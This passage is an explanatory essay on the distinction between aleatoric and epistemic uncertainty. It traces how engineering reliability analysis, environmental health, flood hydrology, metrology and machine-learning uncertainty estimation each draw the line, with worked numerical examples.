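| Time at which the crack starts | 42% | 0% to 100% |
| Speed at which it grows | 42% | 41% to 42% |
| Shape parameter for the starting times | 42% | 37% to 47% |

The first two rows describe the same pipe, the same model and the same knowledge. Each band shows how far the probability would move if someone learned the quantity in the outer loop. Anyone who knew when the crack would start, for example, could say almost for certain whether the pipe would leak by 400 months. Jyrkama and Pandey call these bands sensitivity bounds. They help identify which input matters most, but they don't measure confidence in the 42%. A regulator who took them as confidence limits would wrongly think that the analyst knew nothing in the first case and almost everything in the second.

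The band in the third row does measure confidence, because there the analyst doesn't know the true probability. Jyrkama and Pandey say that nested simulation is appropriate here, where the parameters of a distribution are uncertain. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016), a journal article, makes the same argument. According to the University of Waterloo group's summary, the problem also arises in working software, since a US program for estimating pipe fractures lets users choose the label for many inputs.

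On this reading, most of the differences in the weld study are differences in sensitivity. Only one of its eight cases treated the parameters for the stress and the strength of the metal as uncertain in the way the third row describes.

Sensitivity bounds can still matter to a decision because, as Veneziano argued, they show how much the estimate could change if someone learned the outer quantity. But nobody can learn when a crack will start if it doesn't yet exist, so owners don't need to plan for the changes in the band from 0% to 100%. The band would be relevant if the crack had already started and inspectors could date it.

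### Learning about a system or changing it

The label can help an engineer decide whether to reduce a risk by studying the system or altering it. Suppose a valve has a 1% chance of failing when needed. In the first column of results below, the valve has an independent 1% chance of failing on each demand. In the second, 1% is the probability that this type of valve has a defect that makes every one of them fail every time. A valve of another type also has a 1% chance of failing, independent of the first.

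| What the engineer does | Failure probability if the 1% is chance | Failure probability if the 1% is a shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Installs one valve | 1% | 1% |
| Adds a second valve of the same type | 0.01% | 1% |
| Tests one valve, and switches to the other type if it fails | 1% | 0.01% |
| Adds a second valve of the other type | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Redundancy helps protect against random failures, while testing reduces uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. An engineer who is unsure which kind of uncertainty applies can buy a second valve from a different manufacturer, which helps in both cases as long as the two designs share no defect.

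Testing the valve helps only because the engineer switches to another type if it fails the test. Likewise, digging the trench at the plant site would lower the expected risk only if someone would act on the result.

Vrouwenvelder describes a method for deciding whether an inspection is worth its cost. The engineer lists the possible results, works out the best response to each, and compares the expected cost with that of not inspecting. A simpler version is to ask which result would change the decision and how likely it is. Suppose the plant owner could have the trench dug before construction for $300,000, with a 10% chance of then having to spend $2 million on strengthening. The expected total is $500,000, compared with $2 million for strengthening regardless and an expected $3 million for waiting and risking a retrofit.

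An inspection can also lower the reliability calculated for later years. In one of Vrouwenvelder's examples, inspectors measure a crack in a steel structure in its tenth year. The calculated reliability rises at first because the engineers are less uncertain, but some years later it drops below the original forecast because the crack was larger than they had hoped.

When engineers can't learn more, or when the scatter itself causes the risk, changing the system is often the better choice. In Li and colleagues' structure, a supplier could tighten production tolerances to reduce the standard deviation of strength from 10 to 8, which would cut the failure probability from 0.0027 to 0.0004. Perfect knowledge of the original distributions would leave the probability at 0.0027. Replacing a sensor that gives false alarms, as the National Academies committee on nuclear risk recommended, works the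 same way.

Li and colleagues recommend keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate and using sensitivity analysis to find the parameters that most affect the failure probability, so that engineers know which data to collect first. The National Research Council panel thought that planning research required less. An analyst can try a few extreme assumptions to see which ones change the hazard, then consider how much work it would take to narrow each one. The panel's approach has the advantage of including the work needed to reduce uncertainty, which the label leaves out. Der Kiureghian's textbook gives the example of the depth of the bedrock beneath a planned building. The uncertainty is epistemic because a borehole would determine the depth exactly. But if there is no money to drill and the design can't wait, the engineer has to estimate the depth probabilistically from available information,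 such as boreholes at nearby sites.

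## Where do other risk fields draw the line?

Most of the engineers discussed so far use the words aleatoric and epistemic, even when they disagree about the boundary between them. Toxicologists, flood hydrologists, simulation engineers and measurement scientists face similar problems, but each group has its own test for sorting types of uncertainty, and the tests lead to different answers about what new data can reduce.

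### Health risk: real differences between people

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distinguishes variability from uncertainty when it assesses how chemicals affect whole populations. Variability is the real spread of a quantity across people, places or times, and uncertainty is lack of knowledge. EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) makes this distinction, as the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) had recommended. Some authors instead treat variability as a kind of uncertainty.

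Variability comes from real differences among people, places or times, whereas more or better data can reduce or even eliminate uncertainty. Body weight is the usual example. EPA's *Uncertainty and Variability*, web guidance last updated in October 2026, explains that weighing everyone in a study gives a better average than judging weights by eye. But the assessor can't change what anyone weighs, so the variability remains.

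If adults' weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, weighing 25 people gives the average with a standard error of 3 kg. Weighing 2,500 people cuts the standard error to 0.3 kg, but the standard deviation is still about 15 kg. If everyone swallows 70 micrograms of a contaminant a day, a 50 kg adult takes in 1.4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight and a 100 kg adult takes in 0.7, and no survey will remove that difference.

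That argument is sound for a population, but a doctor who wants the dose for one patient can weigh the patient, and the 15 kg spread then no longer matters. EPA comes close to this point in its handbook, saying that assessors can't reduce "population variability" but can lessen "data variability" by dividing the population into groups with similar characteristics. Grouping people this way is like identifying concrete by the plant named on its delivery note.

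The National Research Council committee's 1994 report listed four ways to handle variability: ignore it, divide the population into groups, use the average, or use an extreme value such as that of the most exposed resident. EPA's old assumption that every adult weighs 70 kg was right to within 25% for most adults and to within a factor of three for nearly all of them, so ignoring the variation did little harm. The committee warned that this might not hold for children.

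The committee's best illustration is the distance to the moon, which ranges from 221,460 to 252,710 miles because the orbit is elliptical. Astronomers with only a few scattered measurements might have blamed the spread on faulty instruments or concluded that the orbit was random. With enough dated measurements, they can work out the ellipse and calculate tonight's distance. The distance still varies as much as before, but they are no longer uncertain about it.

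Later guidance dropped a qualifier. *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report *Science and Decisions*, defines variability as "usually not reducible by further measurement or study". Eleven pages later, the chapter says analysts can characterise variability better but never reduce it, and EPA's handbook cites the report for this unqualified version. Much the same happened to the earthquake committee's qualifier, "for all practical purposes".

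EPA was more careful in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014), which attributes some variability to inherently random processes, such as wind speed. It attributes the rest to differences that scientists could explain in principle but not with current models or data, such as the range of blood lead levels in young children after the same exposure. Calling such differences irreducible is a prediction that toxicology will not explain them, and a new blood or genetic test could prove it wrong.

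Scientists have already explained some differences of this kind. The 2009 chapter lists estimates that arsenic is about 20 times more likely to cause lung cancer in smokers than in nonsmokers, and that aflatoxin, a mould poison, carries 10 to 30 times the liver cancer risk for people with hepatitis. A clinician can ask about smoking and test for hepatitis. The list also includes chance, with an estimate that random events in the body give one person in a thousand about 100 times the median risk of liver cancer.

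Estimates of variability can be very uncertain. In an analysis described in the 1994 report, Dale Hattis and colleagues combined 61 studies of traits that probably affect cancer risk, such as how fast people repair damaged DNA. They estimated that the logarithm of susceptibility has a standard deviation between 0.9 and 2.7. At the low end, a person two standard deviations above the median is about 36 times as susceptible as a person two standard deviations below it. At the high end, the factor is about 50,000. Measuring more people would narrow this range, but nobody expects the standard deviation to be zero.

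Regulators separate uncertainty from variability because the two call for different decisions. In *Aggregation*, another chapter of the 1994 report, the committee writes that uncertainty forces regulators to judge how likely the risk estimate is to be wrong for everybody, while variability forces them to accept that some people certainly face more risk than any figure the regulators pick.

Consider a hypothetical town of 10,000 people to see the difference between uncertainty and variability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chemical gives everyone in the town a 1 in 100 risk of cancer, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The town will have about 100 cases or none, and research on the chemical could show which. Now suppose instead that the chemical is known to give a 1 in 100 risk to the one resident in ten who carries a certain gene, and no risk to the rest. The town will have about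 ten cases, all among the carriers. The expected number of cases is ten in both examples, but in the second the regulator already knows that some residents face ten times the average risk, and has to decide whether to give them extra protection.

Merging the two layers gives the risk to a randomly chosen resident, the health equivalent of predictive variance. The committee thought this less useful to regulators, who focus mainly on people who are highly sensitive or highly exposed.

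On a strictly Bayesian view, additional information never increases uncertainty on average, provided the analyst has specified the structure of that uncertainty correctly. The 2009 chapter mistakenly leaves out "on average". A particular result can increase uncertainty, as when four failures in ten demands widened the analyst's curve for the new valve.

### Floods: the river's variability and the hydrologist's ignorance

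Flood hydrologists use terms closer to the engineers'. *Separating natural and epistemic uncertainty in flood frequency analysis* (Merz and Thieken, 2005) distinguishes natural uncertainty, which stems from the variability of the process that produces floods, from epistemic uncertainty, which stems from incomplete knowledge of that process. In flood frequency analysis, a hydrologist fits a probability distribution to a river's past floods, often the highest flow of each year, and uses it to estimate how often a given flow will occur. Merz and Thieken use the distribution itself to represent natural uncertainty and treat doubt about which distribution is right as epistemic.

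Suppose a river's yearly peak flows average 1,000 cubic metres per second with a standard deviation of 300, and follow a Gumbel distribution, a curve with a long upper tail that hydrologists often use for yearly maxima. The flow with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year is then about 1,940. A hydrologist who estimated the curve from 50 years of records would have a 95% interval of roughly 1,610 to 2,270 for that flow. With 650 years of records, the interval would shrink to roughly 1,850 to 2,030, but next year's peak would still have a standard deviation of 300.

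*Decreasing uncertainty in flood frequency analyses by including historic flood events* approximates a 650-year record for the Rhine by adding about 600 years of historical floods to the measured series to narrow the confidence intervals. Natural processes and human work have changed the river since the earliest of those floods, so the researchers used a hydraulic model to adjust each old flood for the changes. The old floods are comparable with the measured ones only after that adjustment, and any error in the model carries over into the record. Historical sources also tend to mention only large floods, so they provide less information than 600 years of complete measurements would.

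Two hydrologists doubt, for opposite reasons, that uncertainties can be sorted this cleanly. Keith Beven argues that much hydrological error is epistemic and does not behave like random draws from a distribution. In *Facets of uncertainty* (2016), he warns that such errors can put "disinformation" into the data used to fit models and can make a model's errors change character arbitrarily over time.

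A rain gauge example with invented figures shows how that could happen. Suppose the gauges all stand in a valley and miss the fifth of the rain that falls on the hills. If each storm's error were an independent draw with a standard deviation of 20%, the average over 100 storms would be off by only about 2%. But the gauges miss the same share in every storm, so the total is still 20% too low after 100 storms. A hydrologist who assumed independent errors would claim ten times more precision than the data support. In some storms, the river might even carry away more water than the gauges caught. No model that conserves water can reproduce such a storm, and adjusting the model to fit it better will make the model worse.

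The epistemic part of the error here comes from ignorance, so it is usually called "reducible". Recording another hundred storms at the same gauges won't reduce it, but adding a gauge on the hill would. For this reason, Beven (2018), in *On hypothesis testing in hydrology*, names better observational methods as one of the most effective ways to limit the damage that epistemic uncertainty does. Beven also wants hydrologists to set out the assumptions behind each uncertainty estimate in a "condition tree", so that a decision maker can trace which ones matter.

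Demetris Koutsoyiannis, in *HESS Opinions "A random walk on water"* (2010), calls uncertainty "an intrinsic property of nature" and rejects splitting a natural process into a lawful part and a random part. Even a tiny uncertainty about a river's starting state can make its later behaviour unpredictable, though every step follows from causes. In the 2009 lecture on which the article builds, Koutsoyiannis defines randomness as unpredictability. A hydrologist may understand and explain a process without being able to predict it, and whether predictability or randomness dominates depends on how far ahead the forecast extends.

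Suppose today's flow explains 81% of the variance in tomorrow's, and each further day multiplies that share by 0.81. Today's flow then explains 23% of the variance a week ahead and 0.2% a month ahead, so how much of the river's behaviour is random depends on the lead time. On this view, new measurements of the river's present state improve forecasts only at short lead times. Beyond that, a long record can at most show how widely the flow varies.

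Beven and Koutsoyiannis were not replying to each other in these papers, although Koutsoyiannis handled Beven's 2016 article as journal editor. Both could be right about the same river, since a bad gauge network can spoil a forecast for tomorrow and sensitivity to the starting state can spoil one for next year. They disagree about how to treat the errors that remain after a hydrologist has fitted a model. Someone persuaded by Koutsoyiannis would describe them with a probability distribution, while someone persuaded by Beven would first ask whether they come from a mistake. A hydrologist can partly check this by comparing the errors between the two halves of the record. If the errors have drifted, a single distribution for all of them is wrong. But a constant error like the valley gauges' would pass that test, and only a different instrument would expose it.

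### Computer simulation: a different mathematics for ignorance

Among engineers who use computer simulations to judge designs, labelling an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic can decide which mathematics they apply. Jon Helton and William Oberkampf, both long associated with Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, have worked on this approach, as have Oberkampf's co-author Christopher Roy and the risk analyst Scott Ferson, who often prefers the terms "variability" and "incertitude". If a quantity varies from case to case, its uncertainty is aleatoric and it gets a probability distribution. If it has one value that nobody knows, its uncertainty is epistemic and it gets an interval, which gives the lowest and highest possible values without showing which values in between are more likely.

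In the 1996 special issue on the two kinds of uncertainty, Ferson and Lev Ginzburg argued that expressing ignorance as a probability distribution makes answers look more precise than they are. Suppose an engineer knows only that a wind speed lies between 10 and 20 metres per second. Spreading probability evenly over that range gives a 50% chance that the speed exceeds 15. But the engineer knows just as little about the wind pressure, which depends on the square of the speed, and spreading probability evenly over the possible pressures gives a 58% chance. The engineer had the same knowledge in both calculations, so at least one of the figures must rely on information the engineer didn't have.

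A probability box, or p-box, combines an interval with a distribution. Suppose the load on a bracket varies from day to day, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 kilonewtons (kN). The average load depends on the weight of a machine that nobody has weighed, and the engineer knows only that the average lies between 18 and 22 kN. The bracket fails if the load goes above 30 kN.

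To draw the box, the engineer plots the probability that the load is no more than x, for every x. An average of 18 kN gives an S-shaped curve, and an average of 22 kN gives the same curve shifted 4 kN to the right. The p-box is the region between the two. At 20 kN, the left curve gives 69% and the right curve 31%, so the probability that the load is no more than 20 kN lies between those figures. The gap between the curves comes from not knowing the machine's weight, and their slope comes from the daily variation.

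| What the engineer knows about the average load | Chance that a day's load exceeds 30 kN |
|---|---|
| Between 18 and 22 kN | 0.13% to 2.3% |
| Between 20 and 21 kN, after a rough weighing | 0.62% to 1.2% |
| Exactly 20.5 kN | 0.88% |

Weighing the machine merges the two curves into one, which still has a standard deviation of 4 kN. To narrow that curve, the engineer would need a new variable, such as which jobs the machine will do tomorrow.

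Samples of the varying quantity also narrow a p-box. If the engineer doesn't know the shape of the load's distribution, a standard statistical method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band, puts limits above and below the cumulative distribution of the measured loads. At 95% confidence, the limits lie about 41 percentage points from that curve with 10 independent measurements, about 13 points with 100, and about 4 with 1,000. More measurements narrow the box toward the load's true distribution, not toward a single value, because the load still varies.

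Roy and Oberkampf described in 2011 how to build a p-box with a large simulation. They used the same two loops as the reactor weld study, with the unknown constants in the outer loop, so each set of values for them produces one curve. The weld analysts took percentiles across their outer draws, but an analyst building a p-box keeps only the outermost curves, because an interval gives no reason to consider one value likelier than another.

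The label therefore matters more here than in ordinary probability calculations. The National Research Council's earthquake panel could show that relabelling doesn't change the mean hazard, but a p-box has no single mean. If the machine's contribution changed every day, with averages spread evenly from 18 to 22 kN, the chance of exceeding 30 kN on a given day would be 0.81%. If the same contribution were treated as fixed but unknown, the result would be a range from 0.13% to 2.3%.

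Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, objected to methods that give intervals instead of single probabilities in a 2010 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Critics say that probabilities are too precise when knowledge is poor, and Aven replied that these critics assume a risk assessment should report the true risk. If an assessment is meant to describe the analysts' own uncertainty, a probability can still do that. Intervals often fail to give a decision maker enough to act on.

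The range from 0.13% to 2.3% illustrates Aven's point. If a company accepts designs with a daily failure chance below 1%, the range doesn't settle whether this design is acceptable. An engineer who spreads probability evenly over the possible averages can report 0.81%, and add that there is about a one in three chance that the true figure is above 1%. If the engineer has reason to think 22 kN is unlikely, an interval leaves out that knowledge. Without such a reason, the "one in three" depends on the even spread, and the wind example shows how arbitrary that can be. The range at least makes clear that someone should weigh the machine.

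The two camps met at a workshop that Sandia held in Albuquerque in August 2002. The organisers sent participants small challenge problems. In the simplest, y = (a + b)^a, where a lies between 0.1 and 1 and b between 0 and 1. Careful interval arithmetic shows only that y lies between 0.69 and 2. An analyst who also assumes that a and b are independent and uniformly distributed would conclude that y has only about a 1% chance of exceeding 1.8. Harder problems supplied conflicting expert intervals, or mixed intervals with distributions.

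Participants used about a dozen methods, including p-boxes. In their published summary, Ferson, Helton, Oberkampf and colleagues reported that participants disagreed widely about methods and foundations but largely agreed on the answers to the problems. Some maintained that ordinary probability could handle every kind of uncertainty, but most agreed that epistemic uncertainty raises special issues.

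### Metrology: sorting the methods

Metrologists, who study measurement, use two labels that outsiders easily mistake for aleatoric and epistemic. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which seven international organisations issued in 1993, divides evaluations of uncertainty into Type A and Type B. Type A evaluations use the statistics of repeated readings, while Type B evaluations use anything else, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with the instrument.

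The labels describe how someone arrived at a figure, not the nature of the uncertainty. The guide states that the classification is "for convenience of discussion only". It expresses both types as standard deviations so that a laboratory can combine them by one rule.

Take the thermometer whose readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2°C. The average of 16 readings has a standard uncertainty of 0.5°C, which is a Type A figure. Suppose the calibration certificate says only that the thermometer may read up to 0.6°C too high or too low. The guide's usual treatment is to spread probability evenly over that range, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6/√3, or 0.35°C. This is a Type B figure. The laboratory squares both, adds them and takes the square root, for a combined uncertainty of 0.61°C. (Ferson and Ginzburg would presumably object to the even spread.)

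With 1,600 readings the Type A figure falls to 0.05°C, and the combined uncertainty is 0.35°C. Any further reduction has to come from a better calibration. If a new certificate cuts the possible error to 0.1°C, the Type B figure falls to 0.06°C and the combined uncertainty to 0.08°C.

The Type A uncertainty here shrinks as the laboratory takes more readings, so it isn't aleatoric in the sense of irreducible. As Ferson argued about sensor noise, uncertainty about a fixed temperature is epistemic even when it comes from scatter in the readings.

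The label also changes from one laboratory to the next. If the technicians who calibrated the thermometer worked out their uncertainty from repeated readings, the figure is Type A for them but Type B for the customer who copies it from the certificate. A statistical figure is not always the more trustworthy of the two. According to the guide, a standard deviation estimated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%, so good prior knowledge of an instrument can be worth more than a short run of readings.

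| Field | Pair of terms | What decides the label | Case | What new data can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental health | Variability and uncertainty | Whether people, places or times really differ | Body weight | Describe the spread better, and narrow it within groups of similar people |
| Flood hydrology | Natural and epistemic uncertainty | Whether it comes from the river's variability or from incomplete knowledge | The flow with a 1% yearly chance | Longer records sharpen the flood curve, but correcting a shared gauge error takes a new kind of measurement |
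| Engineering simulation | Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty | Whether a quantity varies or is fixed and unknown | Load on a bracket | Close the probability box to a single curve |
| Metrology | Type A and Type B evaluation | Whether the figure comes from statistics on repeated readings | A thermometer | Reduce both, through more readings or better calibration |

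## Does the claim hold up in machine learning?

Machine-learning researchers took the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from engineering and put even more emphasis on reducibility. A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples, called training data, to predict an output from an input, such as the name of an object from a photograph of it. Its prediction can be wrong because it was trained on too few examples or because the input doesn't determine the answer.

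A 2017 paper on computer vision by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal did much to popularise the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", which Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calls the most-cited definition in the field. Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, credits the distinction to Hora and to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, and also treats epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. Their example is the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether it means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary would tell them what the word means. They write that no extra information could settle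 the coin toss for anyone but Laplace's demon, although the Harvard coin machine suggests that precise knowledge of the launch would be enough.

Classifying uncertainty as aleatoric matters when a system can act on the classification. In active learning, a system picks which examples people label next, and it should pick ones it can learn from. A system can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person.

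### Splitting entropy between models

Labels such as "cat" and "dog" have no variance, so researchers usually measure uncertainty about them with entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible labels. Entropy is zero bits if one label is certain, and one bit for a fair coin. Given a set of candidate models θ, the entropy of their averaged forecast splits into two parts:

H(E[p(y|θ)]) = E[H(p(y|θ))] + I(Y; θ)

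The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual models, which researchers treat as aleatoric. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much the models disagree and is treated as epistemic. The split plays the same role as the law of total variance did for the valve. Researchers often get the candidate models by training the same neural network several times from different random starting points, which gives a "deep ensemble".

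Suppose two equally plausible models estimate the probability that a photograph shows a cat. In every row of this table their estimates average 50%, so the total uncertainty is one bit.

| The two models' forecasts | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0% and 100% | 0 | 1 bit |

*JUCAL* illustrates the extremes with a group of doctors. In the top row they all say they can't make a diagnosis, and in the bottom row they give contradictory diagnoses.

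Researchers disagree about whether the bottom row shows the most epistemic uncertainty possible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a rival approach that counts how many models remain plausible. By that measure, a learner who has narrowed the models to two has little epistemic uncertainty, and one who finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible has the most. Yet mutual information gives the second learner only 0.28 bits. A third approach measures how far the input lies from the training data, and can't rank the two learners without more information.

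*JUCAL* treats both cases as very high epistemic uncertainty and doesn't rank them. Neural networks often give forecasts close to 0% or 100% for inputs unlike their training data, so a split between the extremes rarely rules out the probabilities in between.

### Two meanings of irreducible error

Researchers also disagree about aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose an outcome equals the square of the input plus noise with a variance of 1, and the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 3. A straight-line fit will end up with an average squared error of about 2.42, no matter how much data is collected. Fitting a curve would reduce the error to 1.

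Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in the chosen class makes, which here is 2.42. Others define it as the spread of outcomes for a given input, which is 1. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the difference of 1.42 is therefore aleatoric under the first definition and epistemic under the second. The definition matters in practice because a researcher who considers the 1.42 irreducible has no reason to try fitting a curve.

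*JUCAL* plays down the conflict because a large enough neural network can approximate almost any relationship, which closes the gap. This is a fair answer when data are plentiful. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that flexible models leave more uncertainty about which candidate model is right, especially when data are sparse, so the researcher may only replace one source of error with another.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces much of the confusion to Kendall and Gal's paper and related work by Gal and others from 2016 and 2017. Between them, these papers use "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the expected-entropy term and the uncertainty left after infinite data. These can coincide but generally differ. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead define the irreducible part as the uncertainty a learner would expect to keep after unlimited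 data. It has no definite value until someone specifies how to score errors, how the learner updates, and which policy decides what data to collect. For example, a learner that gathers photographs only in daylight may have a different irreducible part from one that also gathers them at night.

They also found that mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty will eventually go away, and that total entropy was a better one in some of their experiments. Mutual information was still better for choosing examples in active learning, probably because it tracks how much the model will learn from the next few labels, and active learning rarely involves planning further ahead.

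### More rows or more columns

If a data set is a table with one row per example and one column per measured feature, a researcher can add either. *JUCAL* lists what each remedy should do on average:

| Remedy | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More training examples | Falls | No effect |
| Better prior assumptions | Falls | No effect |
| More features for each example | Usually rises | Falls, or stays the same |
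| Less noise | Falls | Falls strongly |

The third row combines the conditioning inequality from the concrete stockpile with the drawback of estimating more things from the same data. *JUCAL* illustrates it with a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, and adding the location explains much of the difference.

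The entries are averages, so new information can still make a single case harder to predict. If learning that the $10 million apartment mentioned earlier is a Park Avenue penthouse raises its chance of a sale from 1% to 50%, its entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, even though knowing the location makes listings easier to predict on average.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on what counts as one example, or row, in the data. A hospital that records patients' blood pressure over time could treat each patient as one example. More frequent readings then add features, and the uncertainty they remove was aleatoric. If the hospital treats each reading as an example, the same readings add rows, and the uncertainty they remove was epistemic. *JUCAL* recommends defining an example before using either term.

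A researcher could in principle estimate the two parts first, then use the table to decide whether to collect more rows or more columns. In *JUCAL*'s tests on six text-classification tasks, the epistemic share after training on a reduced data set roughly indicated which tasks would benefit from the full one. But the paper calls the estimates noisy and hard to compare between data sets, and the tests didn't cover adding columns.

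### Do the two estimates measure different things?

The plan works only if a system can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. But *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that the two estimates influence each other during training and that the aleatoric estimate is unreliable for inputs unlike the training data.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh ran a much larger test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They applied the entropy split to twelve methods that produce a spread of forecasts, and checked whether photographs with a high aleatoric estimate also had a high epistemic one. They measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the photographs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for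 all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. (Kirchhof and colleagues quote the range as 0.8 to 0.999.) The epistemic estimate was also about as good as the aleatoric one at predicting where human labellers would disagree, a task at which the aleatoric estimate should have been better.

Some correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is natural, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones and a model therefore trains on fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. When they paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a separate measure of how far a photograph lies from the training data, the correlation was only 0.15. So the high figures come mainly from the way the formula splits a single set of forecasts. The distance measure had an advantage,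 however, because they had tuned it on the same kind of distorted photographs they tested it on.

The formula also links the two numbers. For a yes-or-no question, their sum can't exceed one bit, so if the expected entropy is one bit, the mutual information must be zero, however little the models have learned.

Later tests have been more favorable to the methods. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue that correlation between the estimates alone proves nothing, because accurate estimates of two things that occur together must correlate. They instead changed one kind of uncertainty at a time, training networks on 1% to 100% of a data set to vary the epistemic part and randomly swapping a growing share of the labels to vary the aleatoric part. A good aleatoric estimate should respond only to the swapped labels,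 and a good epistemic estimate only to the amount of data.

With an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed. It closely followed the amount of data, and its correlation with the effect of label noise was only 0.015. The aleatoric estimate failed because its correlation with the effect of the amount of data was 0.95 in absolute value. When de Jong and colleagues instead adapted networks already trained on other photographs, as is common practice, the two estimates were almost indistinguishable.

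On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimates rose as the training set grew. Whether this counts as a failure may depend partly on what one expects from an estimate. The valve analyst's estimate also rose when the valve failed more often than expected, and that rise was a correction. A network trained on 1% of the data may likewise be overconfident, in which case more data would correctly raise its aleatoric estimate. But anyone who takes the early estimate as the lowest achievable error will still be misled.

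All these tests are limited because nobody knows the true uncertainty of a photograph. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided this problem by keeping the inputs of 13 real data sets and generating the outcomes from a known random process. They could then calculate both kinds of uncertainty and compare them with the estimates of 17 methods. The true values of the two kinds had a rank correlation of 0.42. For most methods, the correlation between the two estimates was between about 0.33 and 0.57, and for one it was 1.00. The team, which included Mucsányi, concludes that the mixing is less severe than the earlier benchmark suggested, at least by this measure. Both results may be right, because the methods had to predict numbers in this study and sort photographs in the earlier tests.

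Separate estimates can still be wrong. In the same tests, rank correlations with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric estimates and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic ones.

The problem also arises in practical forecasting. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), one model's uncertainty estimates had a rank correlation of 91%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) points to another cause. The epistemic estimate can vanish as networks get larger, so that the total follows the aleatoric part.

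Confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty leads to the wrong remedy. De Jong and colleagues give the example of a system that can't identify an object in a picture. If the object is unfamiliar to the system, a person may recognise it. If something is blocking the view, a person looking at the same picture won't do any better, and the system needs a new picture.

### Data from the wrong place

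Young asks the more basic question of whether more training data would reduce the mutual information if a system could calculate it exactly. A small example is enough to prove that the answer is no.

Picture two machines, A and B, that print H or T whenever someone presses a button. Machine A prints at random. Before delivery, the factory tossed a fair coin once and set machine B to print that result every time. All the training data come from A, and the task is to predict what B will print. (The machines are an illustration; in Young's version they are two inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J fixes the label at input 1.)

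1. The forecast for B is 50% H, so the total uncertainty is one bit.
2. Anyone who knew the factory's coin toss could predict B perfectly. The expected entropy is therefore zero, and the whole bit is mutual information. By the field's own measure, all the uncertainty is epistemic.
3. Machine A's printouts have nothing to do with the factory's toss. After a million of them, the forecast for B is still 50%, and the epistemic term is still one bit.
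4. One press of B's button removes it.

Epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more training data would remove. More printouts from A remove none of this uncertainty, so by that definition it must be aleatoric. But the measure's aleatoric term is zero, so Young concludes that the measure and the definition are incompatible.

The result still holds with some noise. If B prints its set letter only 90% of the time, the candidates for B are the 10% and 90% models in the earlier table, with 0.53 bits of epistemic and 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. Printouts from A change neither figure. One printout from B reduces the expected epistemic uncertainty to 0.21 bits, and a second to 0.12 bits.

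It is more fragile in another respect, because the epistemic term does eventually fall to zero if even a small share of the training data comes from B. The textbook definition is then correct again in the limit. But if only one printout in 10,000 comes from B, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original term remains after 7,800 printouts. A company that can afford only 5,000 is in practically the same position as one that never sees B.

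Young therefore replaces the two categories with three:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the hidden fact were known;
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove;
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove.

The rain gauges in the valley are an engineering example of the last kind, because only a gauge on the hill could measure the rain they all missed. *JUCAL*'s table doesn't cover this case, since it lists epistemic uncertainty as falling whenever training examples are added.

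### When more data raise the epistemic term

Young also proves that data from the usual source can make the epistemic term grow. Suppose a smooth curve runs through measurements taken between −3 and 3, and the analyst wants its value at 4. Two candidate models agree everywhere between −3 and 3, but one makes the curve swing more widely outside that range, so no measurement inside it can distinguish them.

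More measurements show where the curve is heading. At first, both candidates predict a value near zero. Once the data show the curve climbing towards 1, one candidate might predict 1 and the other 1.25, so a difference that already existed between them now affects the forecast. In Young's simulation, the epistemic term rose by about 25% as the number of measurements increased from 2 to 32.

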